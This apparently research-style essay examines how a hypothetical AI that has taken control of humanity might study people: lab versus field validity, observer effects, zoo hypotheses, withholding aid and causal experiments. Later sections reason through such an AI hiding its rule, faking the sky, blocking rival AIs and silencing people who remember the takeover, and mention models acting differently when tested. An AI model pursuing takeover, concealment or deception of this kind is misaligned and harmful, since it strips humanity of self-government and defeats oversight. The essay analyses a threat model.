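Confinement may also reverse the effect of a treatment. *Personality development in non-domesticated house mice* (2025) reports that caged house mice on a rich diet grew more active in how they coped with stress. Two earlier studies of house mice in semi-natural enclosures found that a rich diet made them more cautious, perhaps because a well-fed animal has more to lose by taking risks. These were separate experiments, so differences other than housing may explain the results. But if housing is the reason, someone who relied on the cage experiment to manage free mice would have got the opposite of the effect they wanted.

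A test can also give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Bierbaum, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring exploration*, put female laboratory rats through three open field tests, which measure how far an animal travels in a bare arena. They then tracked the same rats by radio tag for six weeks in a semi-natural environment. Within each setting, some rats were consistently more exploratory than others, but the distance a rat covered in the arena did not predict how it moved or used space over the six weeks. Someone with only the arena results would probably have called the stable differences between rats personality.

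### Where laboratories do well

A custodian AI might learn more from confined people than all this suggests, because psychological effects measured in the laboratory tend to correlate strongly with those measured in more realistic settings. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, collected 82 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) that had estimated the same effect in both kinds of setting, which gave him 217 pairs of results. Without one outlier, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.71, close to the 0.73 that an earlier comparison of 38 pairs had found.

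The correlation between laboratory and field results differed widely between subfields. It was 0.89 across 72 pairs in workplace psychology, which studies topics such as management and productivity, and 0.53 across 80 pairs in social psychology. Without workplace psychology, the overall figure fell to 0.55. In 30 of 215 cases the effect changed sign, meaning that something that increased a behaviour in the laboratory reduced it in the field, or the reverse. Social psychology accounted for 21 of these reversals and workplace psychology for two.

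The previous section's measure of information gain shows how much an AI could learn from such results. Suppose it has no idea whether something makes people more or less generous, which is one bit of uncertainty. If laboratory results point the wrong way in 14% of cases, one result removes about 0.42 bits. At the error rate of workplace psychology it removes 0.81 bits, and at that of social psychology only 0.17. An AI that studied social behaviour in a compound as social psychologists do would therefore remain mostly uncertain, even if it tested enough people to rule out chance.

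Laboratory and field effects also differed in size. Both averaged 0.17 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, but the differences between paired effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, so the typical error was about as large as the typical effect. Small laboratory effects changed sign in the field 23% of the time, compared with 3% for large ones.

Social psychologists study small effects more often, which explains part of their worse record but not all of it. Workplace psychology also did better when Mitchell compared only small effects, or only medium ones. He offered another reason in an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. Workplace psychologists "try to bring the field into the lab" by giving people tasks like the ones they do at work, while social psychologists more often invent a situation meant to arouse the same feelings by other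 means. If Mitchell is right, the two kinds of laboratory differ in how closely they resemble the outside world, though people in both are equally confined for a few hours.

In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2014) reviewed social science experiments run in parallel in both settings and found a correlation of 0.73 between the results. They point out that such pairs are not a fair sample of everything a laboratory might get wrong, because they exist only where somebody thought both studies were worth doing.

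Economists have argued about the same question more heatedly. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), Steven Levitt and John List discussed experiments such as the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and may give part of it to an anonymous stranger. More than 60% of players typically give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money, yet people seldom hand cash to anonymous strangers in the street. Levitt and List thought that laboratories made people look more generous than they are, because players know that researchers are studying them, the stakes are small, and the experimenter decides what choices they have. List had also studied sports card dealers. In a laboratory-style game, they gave better cards to buyers who offered more. At a trading show, where dealers did not know about the study,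 those from out of town hardly did so. They had little reason to care about their local reputation.

Colin Camerer replied in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*, first circulated in 2011. He reanalysed List's data and judged the evidence for a gap weak. He also reviewed other comparisons and found no replicated case in which a laboratory result failed to carry over when the experimenters had closely matched the laboratory to the field. He argued that most experiments test general theories about how people respond to incentives, and that such theories should hold in a laboratory as much as anywhere else.

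Camerer is probably right that there was little evidence of laboratory results failing outright to generalize. But he was defending experiments carefully matched to the settings they were meant to represent, while Levitt and List were mostly criticising experiments without that matching. The dispute therefore gives a custodian AI reason to copy the outside world carefully, but little reason to avoid confinement as such.

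Artificial settings are also the only way to learn some things. Wild rooks are not known to use tools. In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery reported that captive rooks quickly learned to drop stones into a tube to release food, chose stones of the right size, and bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a small bucket. Nobody could have learned this by watching wild rooks, because they have no need for hooks. Similarly, an AI that wanted to know what humans are capable of would have to put them in situations that ordinary life never provides.

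### Representative design

In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a principle, representative design, that makes sense of both the failures and the successes. Psychologists sample people carefully because they want to draw conclusions about people in general. Brunswik pointed out that they also want to draw conclusions about situations in general, yet they usually test people in only one or two situations they devised themselves. A study with a representative design samples situations from the setting the researcher wants to learn about, as well as people from the population.

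He tried this on the perception of size by having a student go about her normal life rather than look at discs in a darkened room. He stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Her estimates followed the true sizes very closely.

The principle is easy to state in symbols. Let b(s) be how often people do something in situation s, p(s) the share of ordinary cases in which that situation arises, and q(s) its share of the study. The error from studying the wrong situations is

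error = Σ [q(s) − p(s)] b(s)

Suppose that people return 90% of the lost wallets they find among neighbours and 50% of those they find among strangers, and that 80% of wallets turn up among neighbours. The ordinary rate of return is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. A researcher who drops every wallet in a railway station will find a rate of 50%. People in the station behaved naturally, and the researcher may have measured them perfectly, but the result is 32 points below the ordinary rate because all the wallets were dropped among strangers.

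Psychologists have often found that people are overconfident when they answer general-knowledge questions. But experimenters tend to pick questions that are interesting because the obvious answer is wrong. In a 1991 study by Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting, participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 14 percentage points on questions of this kind. When the researchers instead asked which of two German cities was larger, and drew the cities at random, the overconfidence disappeared. Later researchers have disputed whether it always disappears so completely, but the choice of questions evidently caused some of the apparent overconfidence.

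The error in Brunswik's sense is zero when q matches p or when b is the same in every situation, so caged people would serve well enough for some questions and badly for others. An AI could also avoid the error without releasing anyone. It could test people in each situation separately, by building a railway station and a neighbourhood, and then weight the results by how often each situation occurs in ordinary life.

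To do so it must know the weights, which it can learn only from ordinary lives or records of them. It must also know which situations belong on the list. Nobody could have adjusted the old mouse experiments for a missing microbiome until someone had examined wild mice. The people who put unrelated wolves together would have chosen a family if they had known that wild packs were families. A compound can reproduce a feature of ordinary life only after somebody has noticed that the feature matters, so an AI would have good reason to observe people living naturally before it confined anyone. That reason would weaken once the AI had learned what mattered, but would grow stronger again whenever ordinary life changed.

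### Realistic settings without freedom

For results to be valid, a setting must resemble its target in the ways that matter, but the subjects don't have to be free. Rosshart's wildlings lived their whole lives in a laboratory, but they had the right microbes, and that seems to have been enough to predict the reaction to two drugs. *Natural microbial enrichment modulates microglial states and transcriptional programs* (2026) describes "indoor rewilding", in which laboratory mice live in a controlled indoor ecosystem with natural microbes and develop more mature immune systems. The Cornell mice that lost their fear of the maze did go outdoors, but into an enclosure where researchers could catch them again.

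No single method makes an animal's conditions natural in every respect. *Comparison of naturalization mouse model setups uncover distinct effects on intestinal mucosa* (2025) compares two methods, a farmyard-like pen and shared housing with wild or pet-shop mice, and reports that they affected the mice's microbes and immune systems differently. Human researchers have to choose between such methods based on their question and budget. An AI could combine them, or build a different setting for every question.

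Human researchers also confine animals partly because they can't measure much outdoors, but that reason is weakening too. EARA's *Device allows brain research in mice in their natural environments* (2026) describes a small hat-shaped implant, built by a team at Cornell, that records a mouse's brain activity for three to nine hours while it moves about in its natural habitat. The implant can also alter the activity of chosen nerve cells with light. Such instruments give researchers a good deal of control in a natural setting. This removes a reason to cage people, but it doesn't remove the reasons to interfere with them, since the mouse in the field still has an implant in its skull.

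The wolves do show one way in which a study's validity depends on its subjects' freedom. They fought for rank partly because they could not leave, so an enclosure that let wolves behave naturally would need other packs and empty territory that the young could move to. Much of human life also depends on being able to leave. Workers bargain differently when they can quit, couples quarrel differently when they can separate, and villagers put up with a tyrant for longer if there is no other village. An AI that wanted to study any of this would have to let people move between employers, households and towns. It would not have to let them out altogether, because someone who never travels more than fifty miles from home will not reach a fence sixty miles away.

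An AI might also fill a town with artificial people and put one human among them. This could work well for studying the individual, such as how she handles sudden wealth. It would not work for studying the town, because the artificial neighbours would behave as the AI already believed humans behave, and watching them would teach it little about real towns.

### What needs a whole society

To study anything that arises between people, then, the AI needs many real people, and the number depends on what it wants to observe. A village could be enough to study how prices form or how a language begins. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that a few dozen students buying and selling an imaginary good soon settle near the price that economic theory predicts. From the late 1970s, after new schools in Nicaragua brought deaf children together, a few hundred of them created a sign language that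 nobody had taught them.

A village would be too small for the AI to study most of what economists and linguists study. Smith's students did not found firms, invent products, borrow from banks or lose their jobs in a crash. A village cannot support specialists in pension law or lift repair, so it also lacks the trade that specialists make possible. A language with a few hundred speakers is unlikely to develop regional dialects or a literary tradition, and the AI would have to keep several communities in contact to see languages borrow from one another.

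Studying rare events requires even more people. If something happens once a year for every million people, a compound of a thousand will see it about once in a thousand years. To see it a hundred times in a century, the AI would need a million people. Exceptional individuals and inventions that change how everybody lives are often this rare. A small population would also miss their consequences, such as an invention's effects on the wider economy.

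Studying child-rearing would take time as well as a large population. Adults whom the AI moved into a compound would raise their children with habits from outside, so the first generation would show how displaced people bring up children. Only the grandchildren would have parents who grew up there, and waiting for them to grow up would take about half a century, however intelligent the AI was. People who had spent generations in captivity might also be slow to change back after release. *Female behavior drives the formation of distinct social structures* (2024) reports that laboratory mice and mice of recent wild descent formed different kinds of society in the same sort of field enclosure. The two groups also differ genetically, so this is only a hint about people, but it suggests that an AI that bred humans in tanks for a few centuries might not see natural behavior as soon as it released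 some.

Small populations would change genetically too. In an isolated group with N breeding adults who pair at random, the average inbreeding after t generations is about

F = 1 − (1 − 1/2N)ᵗ

where the child of first cousins would score 0.0625. With 50 breeding adults, the average child passes that level in the seventh generation, after about 175 years. With 5,000, inbreeding by then is less than 0.1%. An AI could edit genes or move people between compounds to prevent this, but it would then be choosing their marriages or their children's genes, and would need to know that this changed nothing else it cared about.

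All of this favours large populations, though not necessarily a single one. If an AI divided eight billion people into the thousand isolated societies imagined in the previous section, each would have eight million people, slightly fewer than Switzerland. That would be enough for industries, universities and several languages. The inhabitants might live fairly ordinary lives, but they would have no contact with the rest of the world, so nothing that depends on trade or war between continents would happen.

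Politics is the hardest thing to reproduce, whatever the size of the population. People in a compound can hold elections, but whoever controls the food and the gates has already settled the questions that politics is usually about. Prisoners have factions and leaders, and much of their politics concerns how to get things from the guards. The same would happen in a thousand societies the size of Switzerland, or in an undivided humanity, if people knew that an AI could overrule any government. Parties would compete for its favour, and rebels would try to guess what it would tolerate. A researcher studying how humans govern themselves would instead observe them petitioning the AI.

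## What leaving behaviour undisturbed would require

People would keep petitioning the AI even if it took down every fence, because they would still know it was there. Knowing this might change much more than their politics, depending on how strongly people react to being watched. Social scientists have been trying to measure that reaction for about a century.

### How much watching changes people

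When people change their behaviour because they are being studied, researchers often call it a Hawthorne effect, after Western Electric's Hawthorne factory near Chicago. From 1924 to 1927, engineers varied the lighting in its workrooms to see whether better light made the women there work faster. Textbooks later reported that output rose with every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, supposedly because the women were responding to the attention. Nobody had properly analysed the figures, and most experts thought they were lost. Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston and concluded that the reported pattern was "entirely fictional".

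The engineers always changed the lights on a Monday, since the factory was empty on Sundays. Output rose sharply on those Mondays, but it rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because the women produced little on Saturdays. Later the engineers experimented in only one of the three rooms, and output rose in all three. After allowing for trends and light levels, Levitt and List found output 3–4% higher during experiments. This difference disappeared when they compared only days from the same room, month and year, so something other than the experiments may have caused it. The women also responded slightly more to changes in the lamps than to changes in daylight, as you would expect from an observer effect, but a typical change in the lamps changed output by less than 1%.

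McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, gathered 19 studies designed to detect a Hawthorne effect, all but one of them in health research. In some studies the subjects knew they were being watched, while in others they only answered questions about their habits. Twelve found a statistically significant effect. The reviewers pooled the 14 that recorded whether people did something, and got an odds ratio of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). If half of a group would do something unobserved, this means that about 54% would do it when observed. The reviewers warned against trusting this average, because the studies differed so much in their methods and results. They doubted that there was a single Hawthorne effect, and thought that any effect depended heavily on the task and the setting.

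Hand-cleaning in hospitals shows how large the effect can be. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, studied a German intensive care unit where every hand sanitiser dispenser reported each use by Wi-Fi. On ten mornings a trained student openly watched the staff in two rooms and found that they cleaned their hands 70% of the times that World Health Organization rules required it. The dispensers recorded 3.9 uses per patient per hour during these sessions and 2.6 in the same rooms on mornings without the student. The researchers estimated that staff followed the rules about 53% of the time when nobody was watching, although reducing the 70% in proportion to the fall in dispenser use gives about 47%. Use rose as soon as the student began observing and returned to its old level as soon as the observation ended.

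A well-known hygiene specialist who had observed the same unit over the years recorded rates of 80–85%, so staff may react more strongly to an observer with authority, which an AI that controlled humanity would have. But the amount of sanitiser per use was almost the same with the student present (2.9 millilitres) as without (2.8). The staff knew that the student was counting how often they cleaned their hands, and probably did not think about how far they pressed the lever. If people mainly adjust the behaviour they think an observer is studying, people who did not know what an AI was studying might adjust almost anything.

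An observer can disturb people's behaviour without being in the room. In June 2013, newspapers published leaked documents showing that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney examined whether the news had deterred people from reading about terrorism. He tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, choosing articles that matched the Department of Homeland Security's list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average views fell from about 2.78 million a month before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%. After allowing for the existing trend, he found an immediate drop of over 30%, or just under 25% without the article on Hamas, whose readership had risen sharply during two wars in Gaza.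 Without that article, views had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures and fell by about 26,000 a month after them.

The news reached everyone at once, so Penney had no true control group and could only compare these articles with others on Wikipedia. Interest in terrorism might have been fading anyway. But the agency had been collecting data for years before June 2013 while the readership of these articles kept growing, so if surveillance caused the drop, it was because people had learned about it. The drop also lasted more than a year, whereas the hospital staff went back to their old habits within the hour. The staff could see the student leave, but Wikipedia's readers couldn't tell whether the agency had stopped, and people under a custodian AI couldn't tell whether it had stopped watching them either.

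AI developers have a similar problem, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

### Getting used to the observer, or hiding it

According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, hospitals can reduce observers' effect on staff behaviour by keeping each observation short, giving staff time to get used to the observer, comparing open observers with secret ones, or using sensors instead.

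Field biologists depend on habituation, which means staying near animals until they stop reacting. It allowed Mech to sit within a metre of wild wolves. But habituation can harm the animals even when it works. In the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, chimpanzees that had become used to researchers died in outbreaks of respiratory viruses they had caught from humans.

An AI would not carry viruses, but it would find habituation hard for another reason. Animals learn to ignore an observer who never feeds, hurts or chases them, whereas a custodian AI could decide whether people lived or died. People might still get used to its cameras, as city-dwellers have got used to security cameras, and much of life might carry on as before. People under a dictatorship cook supper much as other people do. Habituation would give the AI good data on everyday routines but poor data on ambition, because people would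 be far more likely to think about the AI before starting a rebellion, founding a religion, or spending ten years learning a profession that the AI could do better.

Secret observers tend to be discovered. *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* reports that some hospitals recruited students to check on staff, who recognised them after about a month. Sensors can be used for longer. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a study of a São Paulo intensive care unit, human observers recorded staff cleaning their hands on 56% of the occasions when they should have in one phase, and 65% in another. Sensors that ran around the clock recorded 40% when no human observer was there, across more than 26,000 such occasions.

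Using sensors removes only the visible observer. If people know that their ruler has sensors everywhere, hiding each one makes little difference to how they behave.

If everyone knew about the AI, it would also be unable to measure how much that knowledge was distorting its data. Researchers measure an observer effect by comparing how often people do something when they believe they are being watched with how often they do it when they don't. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports that open observers recorded hand-washing rates 7 to 16 percentage points higher than secret observers did in studies before 2009, and 30 to 34 points higher in later studies. The AI would have nobody who believed they were unwatched to use for comparison. It could use records from before its takeover, but people would have changed since then for many reasons, including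 the takeover.

### Concealment, forgetting and custody

An AI's rule is probably the largest intervention in the lives of people who know about it, even if the AI does little else. An AI that wanted to study them could try to hide its rule, wait for generations that had never lived without it, or accept that it was studying people in custody.

The AI would get the best data on how people live when left alone if it hid its rule. This would be easiest if it had gained control quietly, through companies and ministries that already relied on AI systems. People would go on believing that they ran their own affairs. The AI would have to use its power very sparingly, since each use would change what it was studying and might reveal its control.

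If people already knew about the AI, it would need a population that had never heard of it. It could found new societies of children, but someone would have to raise the first generation. Machines disguised as parents would teach the children a language, manners and beliefs that the AI had chosen, so for a long time much of the behaviour it observed would reflect its own choices. The children's descendants would develop customs that the AI had not planned, but only over many generations. Meanwhile, it would have to keep them apart from everyone who remembered the takeover, or kill those people.

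The harm to people who never discovered the truth is harder to judge. Their daily lives might be as free as anyone's today. But they would be wrong about the most important fact about their political situation, and they could never ask the AI for a cure or for their independence.

Waiting for people to get used to the AI would not show it how they live without one. The grandchildren of the people who lived through the takeover might take the AI for granted, as people born in a monarchy take the king for granted, and their behaviour might be quite stable, but they would still be living under its rule. A century's delay could matter little to an AI, but people would have to forget it altogether, and literate societies forget slowly. Serbs still commemorate a battle against the Ottomans in 1389. To speed things up, the AI would have to empty the libraries and silence anyone who passed the story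 on, which would destroy much of the culture it was waiting to observe.

People would lose the least under custody. They could know the truth about their position, argue with the AI about it, and accept its medicine. The AI could still study behaviour that depends little on who is in charge, perhaps including friendship, grief and most of family life. It would lose reliable evidence about free politics, war, and perhaps invention, since people may stop trying to discover what their ruler already knows.

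This choice would also weaken the case for leaving people alone, because research gives the AI a reason to protect natural lives only while there is natural behaviour left to spoil. Once it has accepted that its subjects live in custody, it may lose little more data by imposing a curfew or moving them to a compound. The AI might also combine these arrangements, hiding from a few small societies to learn about free people and using everyone else for questions whose answers custody doesn't affect. Only a small part of humanity would then live undisturbed.

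### The zoo hypothesis

Astronomers have discussed hidden observers since the 1970s as an answer to the Fermi paradox. Planets are common and the galaxy is old, so technological civilisations ought to have spread through it long ago, but nobody has found any sign of them. The radio astronomer John Ball suggested in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that they may be almost everywhere and have set Earth aside as a wilderness area or zoo. He compared this arrangement with nature reserves and with peoples whom governments leave uncontacted. In a perfect zoo, he wrote, the animals would not know that they had keepers (quoted in IFLScience's *The Laboratory Hypothesis*). He therefore predicted that humans would never find the aliens, because "they do not want to be found" (quoted in Nielsen's *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, 2015).

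*Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011), by the astrophysicist Duncan Forgan, gives several reasons aliens might leave humans alone. They might think humans too primitive to talk to, or think it dangerous to interfere with a civilisation at this stage. Their anthropologists and historians might also find a developing civilisation interesting.

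In his "interdict hypothesis" of 1987, Martyn Fogg supposed that civilisations filled the galaxy early in its history and, once they had stopped expanding, came to value knowledge above other resources. They agreed not to interfere with planets that had their own life, because those planets were sources of new information. Fogg's aliens are the closest parallel in this literature to an AI that lets humans live naturally for the sake of the data.

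More recently, Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that information is the only thing an advanced civilisation would want from other planets. Material is harder to haul between stars than to obtain at home, but information is easy to send. Lane also expects such a civilisation to hide, though mainly because others might attack if they learned where it was. He expects it to deal with potential threats as well as study them, so his aliens would be much more dangerous to live near than Fogg's.

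Critics of the zoo hypothesis mostly object that it requires too much agreement. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, calls it an example of the "monocultural fallacy", because it assumes that civilisations which evolved separately would all follow the same rule. The zoo would end if even one of them broke that rule. In an earlier paper, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024), Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch pointed out that the civilisations might have had to follow it for billions of years.

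In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), Forgan simulated civilisations arising at different times and places in the galaxy. Most settings of the model produced several groups that had no contact with one another, rather than one club that could enforce a rule. A single club needed many civilisations that lasted several million years on average and arose no more than a few million years apart. Defenders of the zoo hypothesis reply that the first civilisation could have imposed its rule on all later ones. Amri Wandel has also suggested that aliens may be interested only in technological societies, in which case they would have had to hide for just a few thousand years, or even a few hundred.

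The most common objection to Ball's hypothesis is that everyone able to interfere would have to agree not to. This hardly applies to an AI that controlled Earth alone. It would apply if several AIs shared control, or if copies of one AI diverged over the centuries, because any one of them might interfere out of pity for the sick or because it wanted the land.

Hiding the physical evidence would be harder for the AI than for Ball's aliens. Centauri Dreams also quotes Crawford and Schulze-Makuch, who point out that advanced technology gives off waste heat and spacefaring produces debris. Crawford adds that starlight would push the finest grains of this debris into interstellar space, so specks of unusual alloy might lie in the Moon's soil even if aliens had kept Earth under quarantine. A custodian AI with factories in the asteroid belt would be far closer to Earth than the sources of that heat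 and debris. Astronomers with good telescopes might detect the factories, though a society of farmers with ploughs never would.

The AI could respond by faking the sky. The writer Stephen Baxter suggested something similar in 2000 to explain the Fermi paradox. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) describes his idea as the planetarium hypothesis, in which an advanced civilisation shows astronomers an illusion instead of the real universe. An AI that did this might leave farmers undisturbed, but not astronomers, who would spend their careers studying things it had made up, so it would learn little about how humans discover the truth.

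An observer that keeps a planet as a reserve also gives up the planet's other uses, and it is likely to learn less from each century of watching than from the one before. Civilisations that set aside many planets might lose out to others that used them.

The custodian AI also faces a problem that Ball's zookeepers do not, because humans built it and could build another if it left them alone. Lane points out that AI would make a young civilisation more dangerous to its observers by speeding up the development of everything else. A hidden AI would therefore have to keep stopping people from building another, without letting them work out why their attempts always failed. It would be interfering with science, business and probably war in the kind of society it most needed to hide from.

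### Help as a disturbance

Even a perfectly hidden AI could not help people without changing what it was studying. Primatologists faced this problem at Gombe, in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall began watching wild chimpanzees in 1960. The chimpanzees fled from her at first. After one male took bananas from her camp, she began putting out more, and by the mid-1960s her team was running a regular feeding station. There the researchers could watch, at close range, chimpanzees they would otherwise only have glimpsed among the trees.

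The bananas also changed the chimpanzees' behaviour. Large numbers of chimpanzees and baboons gathered at the station and competed for the fruit. Richard Wrangham, who worked at Gombe, reported in 1974 that feeding had made aggression more frequent. By then the team had cut the supply sharply.

Between 1974 and 1978, the males of the main community at Gombe killed the males of a smaller group that had broken away from it. In 1991 the anthropologist Margaret Power argued that feeding by people had made a peaceful species violent. Evidence from Gombe alone could not show whether she was right, because nobody could observe the same chimpanzees without the feeding. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities, covering 152 known or suspected killings. Communities that people had fed did not kill more often than the others. The number of males and the density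 of the population predicted killings much better than feeding did, and the most violent community, at Ngogo in Uganda, had never had a feeding station.

So the bananas do not seem to have caused the killings, but researchers needed decades and many communities with different histories to find that out. A custodian AI that fed a hungry society would create the same doubt about everything that happened there afterwards. It would have less reason to worry if it was watching hundreds of societies and could leave some of them hungry for comparison.

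When polio reached the Gombe chimpanzees in 1966, killing several and leaving others partly paralysed, Goodall's team gave the survivors oral vaccine hidden in bananas. The team did this because it cared about the chimpanzees, even though leaving them alone would have kept the data undisturbed. An AI that wanted only data might still prevent an epidemic that threatened to kill everyone, since that would end the study. It would not have that reason to stop one that killed a tenth of the population, and might learn a good deal from watching.

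In *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?*, Tough suggested that unobtrusive alien observers might step in to prevent a nuclear holocaust, help to reduce other grave dangers, and even improve ordinary life, but he assumed that they wanted to help.

Since 1987 Brazil's policy has been not to seek contact with isolated peoples in the Amazon, largely because diseases brought by earlier contacts killed many of them. An AI does not carry measles and could cure it, so if it stayed away from people, it would have some reason other than their health.

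Human researchers have also withheld help for the sake of data. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, of 399 Black men with syphilis and 201 without it, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. The researchers misled the men about their illness. Penicillin became the standard treatment in the 1940s, but the researchers withheld it, and the study continued until a newspaper exposed it in 1972.

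The Tuskegee researchers asked local doctors not to treat the men, and when the army called up some of the men during the Second World War, the researchers arranged for it not to treat them either. By the 1940s, a man with syphilis in Alabama might well have found treatment if left to himself, so the researchers had to interfere to observe the disease's "natural" course. An AI that wanted to observe untreated disease in a society with hospitals would also have to interfere.

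Strict non-interference would be less cruel than that, because people would keep any medicine they had developed for themselves, but they would still suffer all the disease, poverty and war they could not prevent. Nearly five million children die each year before their fifth birthday, most of them from causes that a superintelligence could presumably prevent easily. An AI that wanted undisturbed data on the present world would have to let those deaths continue.

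Many more children would die in a society without modern medicine, where historically nearly half died before adulthood. At that rate, a society of eight million people with 40 births a year per thousand inhabitants would lose about 150,000 of the 320,000 children born each year. In the 2012 discussion about AIs that study humans to predict aliens, the critic who expected short lives at historical living standards was thinking of people like these. The critic also mentioned simulated people, brains in vats, and inhabitants of a world like that of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man whose whole town is a television set. Truman's town has modern medical care, but an AI that staged a medieval town to study medieval towns would have a reason to withhold it.

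### Which period counts as natural

An AI that wanted to leave human behaviour undisturbed would have to decide which influences counted as disturbance. Managers of nature reserves have had to make the same choice. In 1963 a committee under the zoologist Starker Leopold advised the US government to keep its national parks as they had been when white people first saw them, or restore them to that state. But Native Americans had hunted in many of these places for thousands of years and regularly set fire to the undergrowth. After the government drove them out and put out the fires, trees spread into meadows that visitors had taken for untouched nature but that burning had kept open.

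The obvious baseline for humans is the day before the AI took over, with its hospitals, schools, elections and wars, but that way of life would be hard to preserve without intervening. Many people already work with AI systems every day. Removing those systems would be a large intervention, and keeping them would mean that people still consulted AIs about their work, health and marriages. The world would also already be changing fast, so the AI would have to either let people's lives move away from the baseline or manage people to prevent it.

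The AI would have some reason to start its societies before industrialisation, and possibly to restart them whenever they came close to inventing AI. It could hide much more easily from people without telescopes or computers, and those people could not build a rival AI. An AI that studied humans as a clue to aliens might also want to see how a species gets from farming to computers.

Early societies would also have drawbacks for the AI. It might be mainly interested in modern people, since they built it, or in things that only modern societies have, such as aviation and stock markets. And if it wanted to study humans as evolution shaped them, farming villages would be too recent. People have lived by hunting and gathering for most of the species' roughly 300,000 years, so human minds and bodies are probably best adapted to that way of life. Common estimates put the world population just before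 farming began at only a few million. An AI that took hunter-gatherer life as its baseline would have to reduce humanity by more than 99%, or wait for it to shrink, before it could leave people alone.

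## What only experiments can show, and how they can be hidden in ordinary lives

Even if an AI solved every problem in the previous section and watched a population without ever disturbing it, it might still not learn what causes what. Watching people shows which things go together, but to find out whether one causes the other, a researcher usually has to change one and see what happens.

### Why watching is not enough

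Suppose half of all people are lonely, and 90% of lonely people sleep badly while 90% of the rest sleep well. Loneliness might keep people awake, or tiredness might make them avoid company. Both predict the same figures, so an AI that began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would still think so after watching eight billion people. A hidden cause, such as night work that disturbs people's sleep and keeps them from their friends, could also produce these figures.

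The AI could tell these explanations apart by interfering. It could toss a coin for each of a few people to decide whether to cut them off from their friends or find them company. If loneliness ruins sleep, their sleep will match their treatment (bad if isolated, good if given company) 90% of the time, and if it does not, the two will match only half the time, by chance. The AI could also force people to sleep well or badly and see who became lonely. The table gives how often the two traits would agree in each case.

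| What is true | Watching | Forcing loneliness or company | Forcing good or bad sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness causes bad sleep | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Bad sleep causes loneliness | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Something else causes both | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A few people would be enough. A match is 1.8 times as likely if loneliness is the cause (90% against 50%), and a mismatch is five times as likely if it is not. If loneliness is the cause, ten trials will typically give nine matches and one mismatch, which makes the odds in its favour

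1.8⁹ ÷ 5 ≈ 40 to 1

If each doubling of the odds counts as one bit of evidence, this is about 0.53 bits a trial. Evidence in this sense can grow without limit, unlike information gain. The first trial removes only about 0.15 bits of the AI's uncertainty. If loneliness is not the cause, ten trials will typically give five matches and five mismatches, which makes the odds about 165 to 1 against loneliness being the cause.

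Real interventions seldom change only one thing. An AI that isolated a man by arranging for his friends to move away would also make him sad, and perhaps suspicious. If he then slept badly, the AI would have to test whether the isolation or the sadness was the cause.

### The causal hierarchy

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, divides questions into three levels. The first is association, such as how often lonely people sleep badly, which someone can learn just by watching. The second is intervention, such as what would happen if somebody made people lonely. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)) to distinguish it from the ordinary probability P(y | x). The third is counterfactual, such as whether a particular lonely woman would have slept well last night if she had had company. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven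 Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop can't tell from its sales records, because it may have raised prices before only when goods were scarce or customers were keen.

Anyone who can answer the higher questions can also answer the lower ones. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), for instance, defines watching as an experiment in which the experimenter forces nothing. But someone who can answer the lower questions cannot always answer the higher ones. In 2022 Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which says, roughly, that for almost every possible system of causes there is another that would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to some intervention. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent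 Causal Models* (2026) describes the theorem as applying to counterfactual questions too.

Intelligence cannot supply the missing answer, because the observations don't contain it. But the theorem applies to someone who has only observations. A superintelligence would also know a great deal about nerves, hormones and human history, and could use that knowledge to rule out many rival explanations. It would also have the results of every experiment humans had published. How much it still needed to interfere would depend on how many questions this knowledge left open, which nobody can estimate now.

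Even an experiment may not show how a treatment affects each person. Suppose half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who take a dummy pill. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and stop everyone else from recovering. A trial of any size would give the same result in both cases, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it.

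### What an observer can recover without interfering

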